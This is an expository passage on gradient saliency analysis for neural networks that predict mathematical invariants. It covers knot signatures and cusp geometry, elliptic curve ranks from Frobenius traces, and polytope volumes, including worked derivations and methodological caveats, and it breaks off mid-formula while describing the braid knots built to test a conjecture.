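# Gradient saliency in neural networks trained on mathematical invariants, and its limits

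## Predicting one mathematical invariant from others

Gradient saliency ranks the inputs of a trained neural network by how sensitive the network is to each one. Sensitivity is measured by differentiating the network's output, or its error, with respect to each input. Some mathematicians now apply the method to networks that predict one numerical property of a mathematical object from others, hoping the ranking will point them to a relation nobody had noticed. In knot theory, it has helped produce at least one theorem. How useful the ranking is depends on the objects, the data and the network.

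### Invariants

An invariant is a quantity that is the same for all equivalent descriptions of a mathematical object. Mathematicians choose which descriptions count as equivalent. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and turning it, moving it or stretching it into a long box changes none of these numbers. Turning or moving the cube also preserves its volume, but stretching it does not, so volume is an invariant only if stretched shapes don't count as equivalent. For every convex polyhedron, vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 (Euler's formula). This is 8 − 12 + 6 for a cube and 4 − 6 + 4 for a tetrahedron.

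Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, use Euler's polyhedron formula as a toy problem. The task is to predict a polyhedron's number of faces from four features (numbers given to the predictor as input): its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. The number of faces is a weighted sum of these features, with weights −1, 1, 0 and 0, plus 2. The weights show that only the numbers of vertices and edges matter. In research problems there are more features, the relation need not be a weighted sum, and nobody knows the answer in advance.

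Invariants also lose information. A cube has the same numbers of vertices, edges and faces as a solid with two triangular, two four-sided and two five-sided faces, so these counts do not identify the polyhedron. Most of the invariants that mathematicians feed to networks also fail to identify the object uniquely.

### Knots

A knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots are equivalent if one can be deformed into the other without cutting the loop or passing it through itself. Most knots are hyperbolic, which means that the space around the loop, called the complement, admits a geometry of constant negative curvature with finite total volume. By a theorem of Mostow, the complement has only one such geometry, so every length or volume in it is an invariant of the knot.

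Three terms from this geometry recur. The *volume* is the hyperbolic volume of the complement. The *cusp* is the part of the complement next to the knot, a tube that is infinitely long in the hyperbolic geometry. The *injectivity radius* at a point is the radius of the largest ball around that point that does not overlap itself, and the knot's injectivity radius is the smallest value at any point outside the cusp. A small value means the complement is narrow somewhere.

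Two numbers describe the shape of the cusp, which matters most later on. When the tube is widened until it touches itself, its surface is a flat torus, which can be cut open into a parallelogram in the complex plane. One side is the longitude, which runs once along the knot, and the other is the meridian, which runs once around it. If the parallelogram is rotated so that the longitude lies on the positive real axis, the longitude is a positive real number λ, the *longitudinal translation*, and the meridian is a complex number μ with positive imaginary part, the *meridional translation*. The real part of μ shows which way the parallelogram leans. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot, a simple knot with six crossings, has λ = 3.9279 and μ = 0.7237 + 1.0160i. A twelve-crossing knot catalogued as 12a52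 has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, which makes a long parallelogram that leans far over.

The *signature* of a knot is defined using a surface whose edge is the knot. A symmetric matrix records how curves on the surface link with one another, and the signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. It is 0 for the stevedore knot and −8 for 12a52. Half its absolute value is a lower bound on the genus (the number of handles) of any surface that the knot bounds in a four-dimensional ball. This definition doesn't involve hyperbolic geometry, so a way to predict the signature from the cusp would be unexpected.

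### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve over the rational numbers is a curve $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers and the right-hand side has no repeated root. An example is $y^2 = x^3 + x + 1$, used in *Mathematical Data Science* (Douglas and Lee, 2025). The points with rational coordinates, together with one point at infinity, form a group. The *rank* is the number of independent points of infinite order in this group, and the curve has infinitely many rational points exactly when its rank is positive. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

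Counting points modulo a prime $p$ is much easier. Modulo 5, the example has eight solutions $(x, y)$; with the point at infinity that makes nine. The *Frobenius trace* $a_p$ compares the count with $p + 1$:

$$a_p = p + 1 - \#E(\mathbb{F}_p),$$

where $\#E(\mathbb{F}_p)$ is the number of points modulo $p$. Here $a_5 = 5 + 1 - 9 = -3$. The absolute value of $a_p$ never exceeds $2\sqrt{p}$, so dividing by $2\sqrt{p}$ gives a number between −1 and 1, a convenient size for a network input. At a few "bad" primes the curve degenerates and $a_p$ is −1, 0 or 1. The *conductor* is a whole number whose prime factors are exactly the bad primes, and it serves as a rough measure of how complicated the curve is. The example has conductor 496, which is 2⁴ × 31.

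Mathematicians have long suspected that the rank and the traces are linked, which was not the case for the signature and the cusp. All the traces of a curve can be combined into a single function, its L-function. According to the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the rank equals the order to which this function vanishes at 1, called the *analytic rank*. However, the conjecture involves infinitely many traces, and a network receives only a finite list of them.

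### Networks, scores and loss

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{(0)}$ is the input, and the entries of the matrices $W^{(l)}$ and vectors $\mathbf{b}^{(l)}$ are the parameters that training adjusts. A common choice of $f$ is $\max(0, t)$. Williamson (2023), in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?*, points out that a network with this $f$ divides the input space into many regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each, so its derivatives are constant inside a region and jump at the borders. Davies and colleagues used a smooth S-shaped $f$ in their knot network,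 which had three layers of 300 units.

The signature and the rank are both integers, and researchers usually treat each possible value as a class. The last layer then produces one number per class, the *class score* $S_v$ for class $v$ (also called a logit). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_v = \frac{e^{S_v}}{\sum_u e^{S_u}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so only differences between scores affect the prediction.

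The *loss* measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is $-\log P_v$ for the correct class $v$. In the example, it is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training starts from random parameters and uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly computes the derivative of the average loss with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Saliency also uses derivatives, but takes them with respect to the inputs while holding the parameters fixed.

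A network with enough parameters can do well on its training examples without finding anything general. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and report the accuracy on those, called the *held-out accuracy*. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the usual three-way split: a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set used once at the end. Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and convolutional neural networks for elliptic curves*, split their curves 80:10:10. They trained a convolutional network (a feed-forward network whose first layers slide a small set of weights along the input) to predict the analytic rank from the traces at the 1,229 primes below 10,000. Its test accuracy was 99.81% on curves with conductor up to 10,000.

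### Pairs drawn from a distribution

The general set-up, in the notation of Davies and colleagues, has an object $z$ and two things that one can compute from it, $X(z)$ and $Y(z)$. For knots, $X(z)$ is a list of geometric invariants and $Y(z)$ the signature; for elliptic curves, $X(z)$ is a list of traces and $Y(z)$ the rank. The mathematician suspects that $X(z)$ carries information about $Y(z)$, draws many objects $z$ according to a *sampling distribution* $P_Z$, and trains a network $\hat{f}$ on the resulting pairs so that

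$$\hat{f}(X(z)) \approx Y(z).$$

If $\hat{f}$ predicts better than chance on new samples from $P_Z$, the invariants are probably related. The network reached 78% accuracy on knots, compared with 25% by chance.

The accuracy expected from guessing depends on how common each answer is. Among the 36,837 curves with conductor up to 10,000, 19,102 have rank 1, so always guessing rank 1 is right 52% of the time. Beating such a baseline doesn't show that a network has found a new relation. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) considers, among other problems, predicting whether a whole number is squarefree, meaning divisible by no square larger than 1. Always answering yes is right about 60.79% of the time, and a network can do better by detecting divisibility by 4, 9 and 25, which is a real but uninteresting pattern.

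A network's failure to predict an invariant supports a much weaker conclusion than success does. Davies and colleagues note that a pattern may exist but be too complicated for the given model and training procedure. Networks can also fail on patterns that are simple for a human. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd, yet Williamson reports that an ordinary network trained on 10% of the strings of length 10 does not reliably predict the parity of the rest. Changing any single bit flips the parity, and networks tend to do badly on functions that are so sensitive to small changes.

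Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proves that, under certain assumptions, neural networks are very unlikely to learn the Möbius function. This function is 0 if a whole number is not squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 according to whether the number has an even or an odd number of prime factors. The networks are fully connected, of any depth and width, and take as input a number's remainders modulo $d$ different primes. Within the range of numbers considered, these remainders determine the number and hence its Möbius value. The proof assumes gradient descent with some random noise in each step. It also assumes that the number of steps, the cap on the gradient's size and the inverse noise level grow no faster than a power of $d$. The probability that the trained network has even slightly lower mean squared error than always guessing 0 then shrinks faster than any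 power of $1/d$. The theorem does not cover every encoding or training method, and Pozdnyakov notes that its assumptions are easy to break, but he still expects the Möbius function to remain too hard to learn.

A network's accuracy on one distribution of examples cannot be assumed to hold on another without a test. The Regina census lists all knots with up to 16 crossings, about 1.7 million; Davies and colleagues also drew about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings, and built some 36,000 more knots from braids to try to break a conjecture. These three sets have different distributions. Samples of elliptic curves also differ, depending on whether they include all curves up to some conductor or all curves with small coefficients $a$ and $b$. Douglas and Lee add that a random sample can represent the whole population better than a complete list of the small cases does.

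### How mathematical data differ from other data

Researchers built most of these tools for photographs and speech, where a label is somebody's judgement or a measurement with error. Mathematical labels follow from definitions, and *Machine Learning in Physics and Geometry* (2023) describes such data as "largely noiseless". The data can still have gaps. The SnapPy software, which Davies and colleagues used for their knots, failed to compute the injectivity radius for 2.8% of the knots in one dataset of smaller knots and for up to 7.8% where the crossing numbers were higher. These failures do not make any label wrong, but they remove complicated knots more often than simple ones and so shift the sampling distribution. KnotInfo, a table of knots with up to 12 crossings, lists the real part of μ without its sign, as Davies, Juhász and colleagues remark. A knot and its mirror image have signatures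 of opposite sign, and a network that received only the unsigned column could not use the missing sign to tell them apart.

Mathematicians can also usually generate another hundred thousand knots when they need more examples, and can deliberately include difficult ones. Repeats are hard to recognise, though, because two very different diagrams can show the same knot. Davies and colleagues dropped any random knot whose invariants all matched those of an earlier one, because otherwise some of the "unseen" test knots would have been in the training set as different diagrams.

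Theorems often relate the features in such datasets to one another. The area of the cusp's torus is λ times the imaginary part of μ, and is at most twice the volume of the knot complement. The length of μ always lies between 1 and 6. If a trace is not −1, 0 or 1, its prime does not divide the conductor. Pixels in photographs are also correlated, but only loosely. In these mathematical datasets, some combinations of inputs belong to no object, but the network still returns a prediction for them.

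Engineers and mathematicians differ most in their aim. An engineer may be content with a classifier that is right 99% of the time, but a mathematician wants a statement about every hyperbolic knot or every elliptic curve, which a single exception would refute. Douglas and Lee hold that claims from data become mathematics only when someone can prove them or prove other claims they inspired. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025), which introduces nine datasets built around research-level problems, similarly warns that high accuracy may be of little value if nobody can extract an insight from the model that leads to a conjecture.

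Extracting the formula is trivial for the polyhedra, because the fitted linear model consists of five numbers that give Euler's formula. The rank network of Bieri and colleagues predicts the rank almost perfectly on the curves it was tested on, but it has 1,294,756 parameters, and a number theorist would learn nothing from reading them one by one. What can anyone learn from the network about why the traces determine the rank?

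## How a saliency score is computed and averaged

One thing that is easy to measure is how a network's error responds to a small change in one input. Take a trained network and one example, such as the geometric invariants of one knot together with its signature. The *saliency score* of feature $x_i$ at this example is the derivative of the loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

with the network's parameters and all the other features held fixed. If the score is 3, raising $x_i$ by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If it is −3, the loss falls by about that much.

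A single knot may be unusual, so Davies and colleagues took the mean of the absolute scores over a dataset $\mathcal{X}$ of $|\mathcal{X}|$ examples:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This is the *averaged saliency* of feature $i$. They plotted it as a bar chart with one bar per invariant, and the tallest bars belonged to the numbers that describe the cusp. Other researchers differentiate a quantity other than the loss, keep the signs, or scale the features differently, and any of these choices can change the order of the bars.

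### One backward pass

Wagner (2023), in *Guiding Intuition with Saliency Analysis*, a set of lecture slides for mathematicians, describes the method as wiggling the input coordinates one by one and observing the effect on the output. Taken literally, this works but is slow. An elliptic curve given by its traces at 1,229 primes would need 1,230 runs of the network, one for the original input and one for each wiggle. The size of the wiggle also has to be chosen, because the function's curvature makes the estimate inaccurate if the wiggle is too large, and rounding errors do if it is too small. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, discuss this trade-off for a different numerical derivative built from the same kind of differences, and put the best step near $10^{-5}$ in double-precision arithmetic.

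Backpropagation has neither problem. It computes all the derivatives at once and exactly, apart from rounding. Write $\mathbf{z}^{(l)} = W^{(l)}\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}$ for the weighted sums in layer $l$, so that $\mathbf{h}^{(l)} = f(\mathbf{z}^{(l)})$, and let $\mathbf{g}^{(l)}$ be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$. By the chain rule,

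$$\mathbf{g}^{(l-1)} = \left(W^{(l)}\right)^{\!\top}\left(f'(\mathbf{z}^{(l)})\odot\mathbf{g}^{(l)}\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The computation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and applies this rule layer by layer, from the last to the first. Since $\mathbf{h}^{(0)}$ is the input, $\mathbf{g}^{(0)}$ is the complete list of saliency scores.

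A small network illustrates the steps. Its inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and its hidden units are $h_1 = \max(0, 3x_1 + x_2) = 5$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) = 0$. The output is $2h_1 + 5h_2 = 10$. If the correct answer is 9 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to the output is 2 × (10 − 9) = 2. Its derivatives with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are then 4 and 10. The weighted sum in $h_2$ is −1, so that unit is inactive and passes no gradient back to the inputs. The inputs enter $h_1$ with weights 3 and 1, so the saliency scores are 12 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. Increasing $x_1$ to 1.001 raises the loss to about 1.012, as the score of 12 predicts.

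Each backward step multiplies by the same matrix as the corresponding forward step, so the whole pass takes about as much computation as one prediction, however many features there are. Training already uses this pass to compute the derivatives with respect to the parameters, and saliency only requires continuing it to the inputs. Howard and colleagues do this in JAX, a Python library, with one function that differentiates and another that repeats the calculation for every example. The scores for each example must stay separate until their absolute values are taken, because otherwise positive and negative scores cancel.

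### From photographs to tables of invariants

The idea is older than neural networks. Davies and colleagues compare it to sensitivity analysis in classical statistics, which studies how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. For neural networks, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) traces gradient-based attribution back to saliency maps, which were introduced to visualise how sensitive one output is to each input. For a photograph, each pixel has a score, and the scores form a second picture that is brightest where a small change would affect the output most.

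People usually look at saliency maps of photographs one at a time, because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. In a table of knot invariants, the volume column contains the volume of every knot, so averaging the saliency scores for that column has a clear meaning. Davies and colleagues also worked on a problem in which each example was a graph. The vertices of different graphs do not correspond to one another, so they instead kept the vertices whose absolute scores exceeded the 99th percentile and counted the kinds of edges between them.

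### Loss or class score

In their main text, Davies and colleagues describe gradient saliency as the derivative of the network's outputs, but the formula in their methods section has the loss. For a classifier, these can give very different averages. The cross-entropy loss for an example with correct class $c$ is

$$L = -\log P_c = -S_c + \log\sum_u e^{S_u}.$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum with respect to the class score $S_v$ gives $e^{S_v}/\sum_u e^{S_u}$, which is the probability $P_v$. The term $-S_c$ contributes −1 if $v$ is the correct class and nothing otherwise. Let $y_v$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Then $\partial L/\partial S_v = P_v - y_v$, and the chain rule gives

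$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_v (P_v - y_v)\,\frac{\partial S_v}{\partial x_i}.$$

The loss gradient is therefore a combination of class-score gradients, with factors that depend on how wrong the network is. For class scores of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the factors are about −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. If the scores are 10, 1 and 0, the factor for the first class is about −0.00017, roughly 2,000 times smaller in absolute value, and the other two are smaller still. In general, the absolute values of the factors add up to $2(1 - P_c)$. This sum is 0.002 for an example the network classifies correctly with 99.9% probability, and at least 1 for every example it gets wrong.

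So confident, correct examples contribute almost nothing to $r_i$. With only two classes, 0 and 1, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = (P_1 - y_1)\,\frac{\partial (S_1 - S_0)}{\partial x_i},$$

and the loss-based average weights each example by the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer. Howard and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1, and it was right on 99.88% of 3,468 held-out curves. That leaves four mistakes. If the network was confident about most of the rest, a loss-based ranking of the primes would mostly describe those four curves and a few borderline ones. The knot network was wrong on 22% of its test knots, so many more examples contributed to its averages, but the difficult knots still counted for most. This may suit someone looking for the limits of a relation. It is less suitable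 for finding the relation that holds in the easy majority of cases.

The same is true of regression. With squared error, the loss gradient is the gradient of the prediction multiplied by twice the prediction error, so an example the network predicts exactly contributes zero.

Howard and colleagues instead differentiate a class score, as do many papers on image classifiers. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, uses the score of the predicted class. This derivative need not shrink as the network becomes more confident, but it can include terms that have no effect on predictions. Adding $5x_i$ to every class score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on differences between scores, but it adds 5 to every score's derivative with respect to $x_i$. The loss gradient stays the same because the factors $P_v - y_v$ sum to zero. Differentiating the difference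 between two class scores avoids both problems, although with more than two classes, researchers have to choose which two to compare. Differentiating the probability $P_v$ also removes the common term, but this derivative shrinks as confidence grows, just as the loss gradient does.

### Absolute or signed

The sign of a score shows the direction of the effect, and taking absolute values discards it. Keeping the signs can lose more. Consider the function

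$$f = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2 + b^2},$$

where λ is the longitudinal translation of a knot and $a$ and $b$ are the real and imaginary parts of its meridional translation μ. (This is the natural slope, the quantity to which the knot study eventually led.) Here $f$ itself takes the place of the loss. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{a}{a^2+b^2},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \frac{\lambda(b^2-a^2)}{(a^2+b^2)^2},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = \frac{-2\lambda ab}{(a^2+b^2)^2}.$$

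In two examples with λ = 10 and $b$ = 1, $f$ is 4 when $a$ = 0.5 and −4 when $a$ = −0.5.

| Feature | Derivative at $a$ = 0.5 | Derivative at $a$ = −0.5 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $a$ | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| $b$ | −6.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |

Doubling λ would double $f$ in both examples, because $f$ is proportional to λ, but the signed averages make it look as if only $a$ matters. The gradients with respect to λ cancel in the average because increasing λ raises $f$ when $a$ is positive and lowers it when $a$ is negative. Such pairs of examples are common in knot data, because taking the mirror image of a knot reverses the sign of $a$ and leaves λ and $b$ unchanged.

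A signed average is the rate at which the mean output would change if the feature shifted by the same amount in every example. An average of absolute values measures the typical size of the response at individual examples, regardless of direction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make a related point about gradients averaged over random noise in the input: the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed version. Computing both averages requires no extra gradient computations. If they have the same size, as for $a$, the effect has the same direction throughout the data. If the signed average is close to zero and the other is large, the direction depends on the example.

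Signs are most useful after sorting the examples. Howard and colleagues average the class score for class $v$ only over the $N_v$ held-out curves $E$ that the network assigns to that class:

$$W_p^{(v)} = \frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{E\text{ assigned to }v}\frac{\partial S_v(E)}{\partial \tilde a_p},\qquad \tilde a_p = \frac{a_p}{2\sqrt p}.$$

Sorting by rank prevents curves of rank 0 from cancelling curves of rank 1, but curves within a class can still cancel each other. Howard and colleagues then divide each saliency curve by its largest absolute value. This shows the shape clearly, but the heights can no longer be compared between the two classes or between two stages of training. Bieri and colleagues also use saliency curves across the primes, which can sometimes be compared with the weights in a known formula.

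### Units

A derivative depends on the units of the feature. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes its values 100 times larger and its saliency scores 100 times smaller, even though the predictions are the same. Similarly, dividing the trace $a_p$ of an elliptic curve by $2\sqrt p$ multiplies the derivative by $2\sqrt p$, which is about 2.8 at $p = 2$ and about 200 at $p = 9{,}973$. A saliency curve that is flat for the normalised traces would therefore fall by a factor of about 70 over this range for the raw traces.

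The usual remedy is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change any derivative. Dividing a feature by its standard deviation multiplies the derivative with respect to that feature by the standard deviation, so the score becomes the change in loss per standard deviation of the feature. If the standard deviations of λ, $a$ and $b$ in the example above were 8, 0.5 and 0.2, the averages of 0.4, 4.8 and 6.4 would become 3.2, 2.4 and 1.28, and λ would move from last place to first. These standard deviations are invented, but λ does differ far more than $a$ or $b$ between the stevedore knot and 12a52.

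Davies and colleagues write that they normalised features by subtracting the mean and "dividing by the variance". Dividing by the variance would not remove the units. If the values of a feature become 100 times larger, its variance becomes 10,000 times larger, so the normalised feature shrinks by a factor of 100 and its score grows by the same factor. They may have meant the standard deviation, but the difference matters to anyone trying to reproduce the bars.

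Wagner recommends scaling the inputs to between 0 and 1 because this helps gradients behave consistently during training. Saliency then measures each feature in units of its range, so a single extreme knot could make a feature's score several times larger. Standard deviations are less sensitive to one outlier, but they also depend on the dataset. Changing the sampling distribution can change a feature's spread, and therefore its score, even if the underlying relation stays the same.

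### Features spread over several inputs

Some invariants need more than one input. Davies and colleagues split a complex number into its real and imaginary parts. For a feature with named values, such as the symmetry group of a knot, they used one input per possible value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others (a *one-hot* encoding). In the chart, the bar for such a feature shows the maximum saliency among its inputs.

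Taking the maximum over a feature's one-hot inputs, rather than the sum, keeps features with many possible values from scoring higher merely because they have more inputs. The maximum can still mislead. Changing a feature's value switches one input off and another on, so the first-order effect on the loss is the difference between their derivatives. If every input had a derivative of 3, the maximum would be 3, but changing the value would have no first-order effect.

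Averaging is another option, which Manko (2022) used in *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* for a problem from geometry and string theory. The data came from the 4,319 three-dimensional reflexive polytopes. (A polytope is reflexive if its corners and those of its dual have integer coordinates.) Each one determines a seven-dimensional curved space, a toric Sasaki–Einstein manifold. The manifold's volume is hard to compute, because one has to cut the polytope into simplices, derive a volume function from them and find the function's minimum. Manko trained a small network, with hidden layers of 60 and 5 units, to predict this minimum from quantities that are easier to compute: the number of corners, the number of integer points on the boundary, the ordinary volume of the polytope, two topological numbers and the coordinates of the corners. The polytopes have up to 14 corners, so the coordinates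 took up 42 inputs, with zeros in the unused places.

With 42 inputs, the sum, mean and maximum can give very different scores. If one coordinate has a score of 0.42 and the rest have 0, the sum and the maximum are 0.42 and the mean is 0.01. If all 42 have a score of 0.01, the sum is still 0.42, but the maximum and the mean are both 0.01. Manko averaged the components and included the result "with a weight reciprocal to their number". This phrase could describe the averaging itself or a second division by 42.

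In the resulting chart, the numbers of corners and boundary points were by far the most salient, and the coordinates were marginal. Manko then retrained the network without the coordinates. At a tolerance of 1%, test accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.2%, and training accuracy fell from 99.3% to 81.8%. At a tolerance of 5%, test accuracy stayed above 99.7%. Manko concludes that the coordinates had mainly caused overfitting, and the much smaller gap between training and test accuracy supports this. However, the five-point loss in test accuracy at the stricter tolerance suggests that the coordinates were also of some use to the network. Their low bar shows that a small network trained on about 2,160 polytopes made little use of them, after averaging over 42 inputs. It does not show that they are irrelevant to the volume, because they determine the polytope and hence the exact answer.

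The high bars need the same caution, because the number of boundary points of these polytopes fixes both the ordinary volume and the Euler number, one of the two topological numbers. The network could have obtained the same information from any of the three. Other researchers had conjectured an upper bound on the minimal volume from data, and Manko proved it. The bound uses the other topological number, the first Chern number, and not the two counts with the tallest bars. Manko credits the network analysis with guiding intuition for the proofs, but did not find the formula behind the network's predictions.

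### Error bars and the choice of examples

Two networks trained on the same problem from different random starting parameters can have different gradients even if they are about equally accurate. Davies and colleagues therefore trained the knot network ten times, with a new random seed and a new split into training and test sets each time, and drew 95% confidence intervals for the averaged saliencies. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of knots does not replace this retraining, because it only makes the saliency estimate for one network more precise.

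If the ten values of $r_i$ have standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval for their mean extends about 0.72$s$ to either side. The value from a single new network will often fall outside this interval, so training one network and getting a different bar does not refute the chart. The networks also share their architecture, normalisation and source of knots, so the interval does not measure the effect of changing any of these.

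Saliency scores also depend on the stage of training. Howard and colleagues computed their saliency curves after successive epochs (passes through the training data). The curves were unstructured noise after the first epoch, but sensitivity was concentrated at small primes after the seventh.

Finally, the average depends on whether the examples come from the training set or the test set. A network usually has smaller errors on the examples it was trained on, so a loss-based average gives those examples less weight. Manko's first network had a training accuracy 15 points above its test accuracy at the 1% tolerance, so the two sets could well produce different bars. The description of the method refers to an average over the training set in one sentence and over the test set in another.

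### What a published plot must state

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution, which they present as a proposal, not an agreed standard. They wrote it for explanations of single predictions, but several items apply directly to dataset averages. Authors should name the quantity they differentiated, say what counts as one feature and how they grouped the inputs, say whether they took absolute values or rescaled anything for display, and report seeds and uncertainty. For an averaged score, they should also report how they scaled the inputs and which examples they averaged over. The three studies compare as follows.

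| | Davies and colleagues | Manko | Howard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Knots | Reflexive polytopes | Elliptic curves |
| Quantity differentiated | Loss (outputs, in the main text) | Loss | Class score |
| Sign | Absolute | Absolute | Signed |
| Scaling of inputs | Mean 0, divided by "the variance" | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Divided by $2\sqrt p$, then standardised |
| Grouping of inputs | Maximum, for named values | Mean | None |
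| Examples averaged | A dataset, without saying which part | Training set or test set | Held-out curves assigned to the class |

Because of these differences, saliency scores from different studies can't be compared. Even within a study, readers need the network's accuracy and the sampling distribution to judge the ranking, since they can't learn anything about the mathematics from the gradients of a network that predicts no better than chance. Davies and colleagues gave both for the knots and published notebooks that regenerate their results, so readers can check the code where the text is unclear.

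## The knot signature: from saliency scores to a theorem

Davies and colleagues suspected that the hyperbolic geometry of a knot's complement carries information about invariants that topologists compute by algebra. Topologists already knew of a few such links, some only conjectured. The best known is the volume conjecture, under which an infinite sequence of polynomials attached to the knot would determine its hyperbolic volume. Existing theory suggested no such link for the signature. Davies and colleagues chose it partly because it is a standard invariant, software computes it easily for large knots, and its integer values suit a classifier.

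A knot's complement, taken with its orientation, determines the knot (a theorem of Gordon and Luecke), so a complete description of the complement would determine every invariant, including the signature. But the network received only an incomplete summary of the geometry, a dozen or so numbers, and nobody knew whether these were enough to determine the signature.

### Data, accuracy and three tall bars

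The inputs included the volume, the two cusp translations λ and μ, the injectivity radius, the symmetry group, the Chern–Simons invariant (another number computed from the hyperbolic geometry) and data on short closed geodesics. A closed geodesic is a loop that is as straight as possible everywhere, like a great circle on a sphere.

The team started with the census of about 1.7 million knots and about a million random 80-crossing diagrams, and added the braid knots later. The census covers simple knots completely, and the random diagrams let the team check whether a pattern also holds for far more complicated ones.

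The network had one output for each signature value in the data. Most of its roughly 200,000 parameters were in the two 300 × 300 matrices connecting its three hidden layers. Davies and colleagues chose settings that seemed reasonable in advance and did not tune them. Training took at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

The network reached its 78% accuracy (against 25% by chance) on held-out knots from a randomly sampled dataset, and no prediction was off by more than 2. The signature of a knot is always even, so every wrong answer was the value next to the right one. A network that had only learned to recognize a few special families of knots would probably have made some larger errors. These errors look more like those of a network tracking a smooth quantity that closely follows the signature but sometimes falls on the wrong side of a boundary between two values.

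In the chart of averaged saliencies, with error bars from the ten retrainings, the bars for λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ were well above the rest. A new network given only these three numbers was as accurate as the original, so the other inputs had not made the first network more accurate.

### The natural slope

The mathematicians now knew which three numbers to examine, but the relation between them and the signature was not linear, and plots of one number at a time did not give a formula. Two topologists at Oxford, András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, worked on this part of the project. The team found that the relation becomes simple after combining the three numbers into one, which they named the *natural slope*. With $\mu = a + bi$,

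$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right) = \frac{\lambda a}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The slope has a geometric meaning. The cusp's torus can be unrolled into a plane where two points count as the same if they differ by a whole number of λs and μs. The meridian then appears as a family of parallel lines in the direction of μ. A walk that leaves one of these lines at a right angle and stops at the next covers a displacement λ − *s*μ for some real number *s*, because the next line passes through the starting point shifted by λ. This displacement is perpendicular to μ exactly when (λ − *s*μ)/μ has real part zero, which gives *s* = Re(λ/μ), the natural slope. The walk therefore runs once along the longitude, minus *s* copies of the meridian. The slope need not be a whole number, because the walk can end at a different point of the meridian from the one where it began.

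For the stevedore knot, the translations given earlier yield a slope of 1.83. Half of this is 0.91, which rounds to the nearest even integer as 0, the correct signature. For 12a52 the slope is −18.61. Half of it is −9.30, which rounds to −10, but the signature is −8. The slope follows the signature over a wide range and misses here by one step, as the network did when it was wrong. The slope also changes sign when the knot is reflected, as the signature does.

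The signature shows a clear linear trend when plotted against the slope. Davies and colleagues fitted a linear model to the slope alone and again reached 78% accuracy. They conclude that the slope linearly captures all the information about the signature that the original network had extracted. That is plausible, but equal accuracy does not quite prove it, since two models with 78% accuracy can be right on partly different knots. Comparing their predictions knot by knot would show whether they are.

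### The first conjecture and the knots built to break it

A linear trend in a scatter plot isn't a statement about every knot. To get one, the mathematicians had to say how far the signature can stray from half the slope. They first conjectured that the volume limits the distance, with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that work for every hyperbolic knot:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

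where σ is the signature. Several large datasets from different distributions supported this conjecture, and it is false.

The counterexamples came from braids. A braid is a set of strands that run side by side and cross over one another, and joining the top ends to the bottom ends turns it into a knot or several linked loops. Write $s_i$ for a crossing between strands $i$ and $i+1$. Davies and colleagues generated braids of the form

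$$\left(s_{i_1}^{n_1}s_{i_2}^{n_2}\cdots s_{i_k}^{n_k}\right)^N,$$

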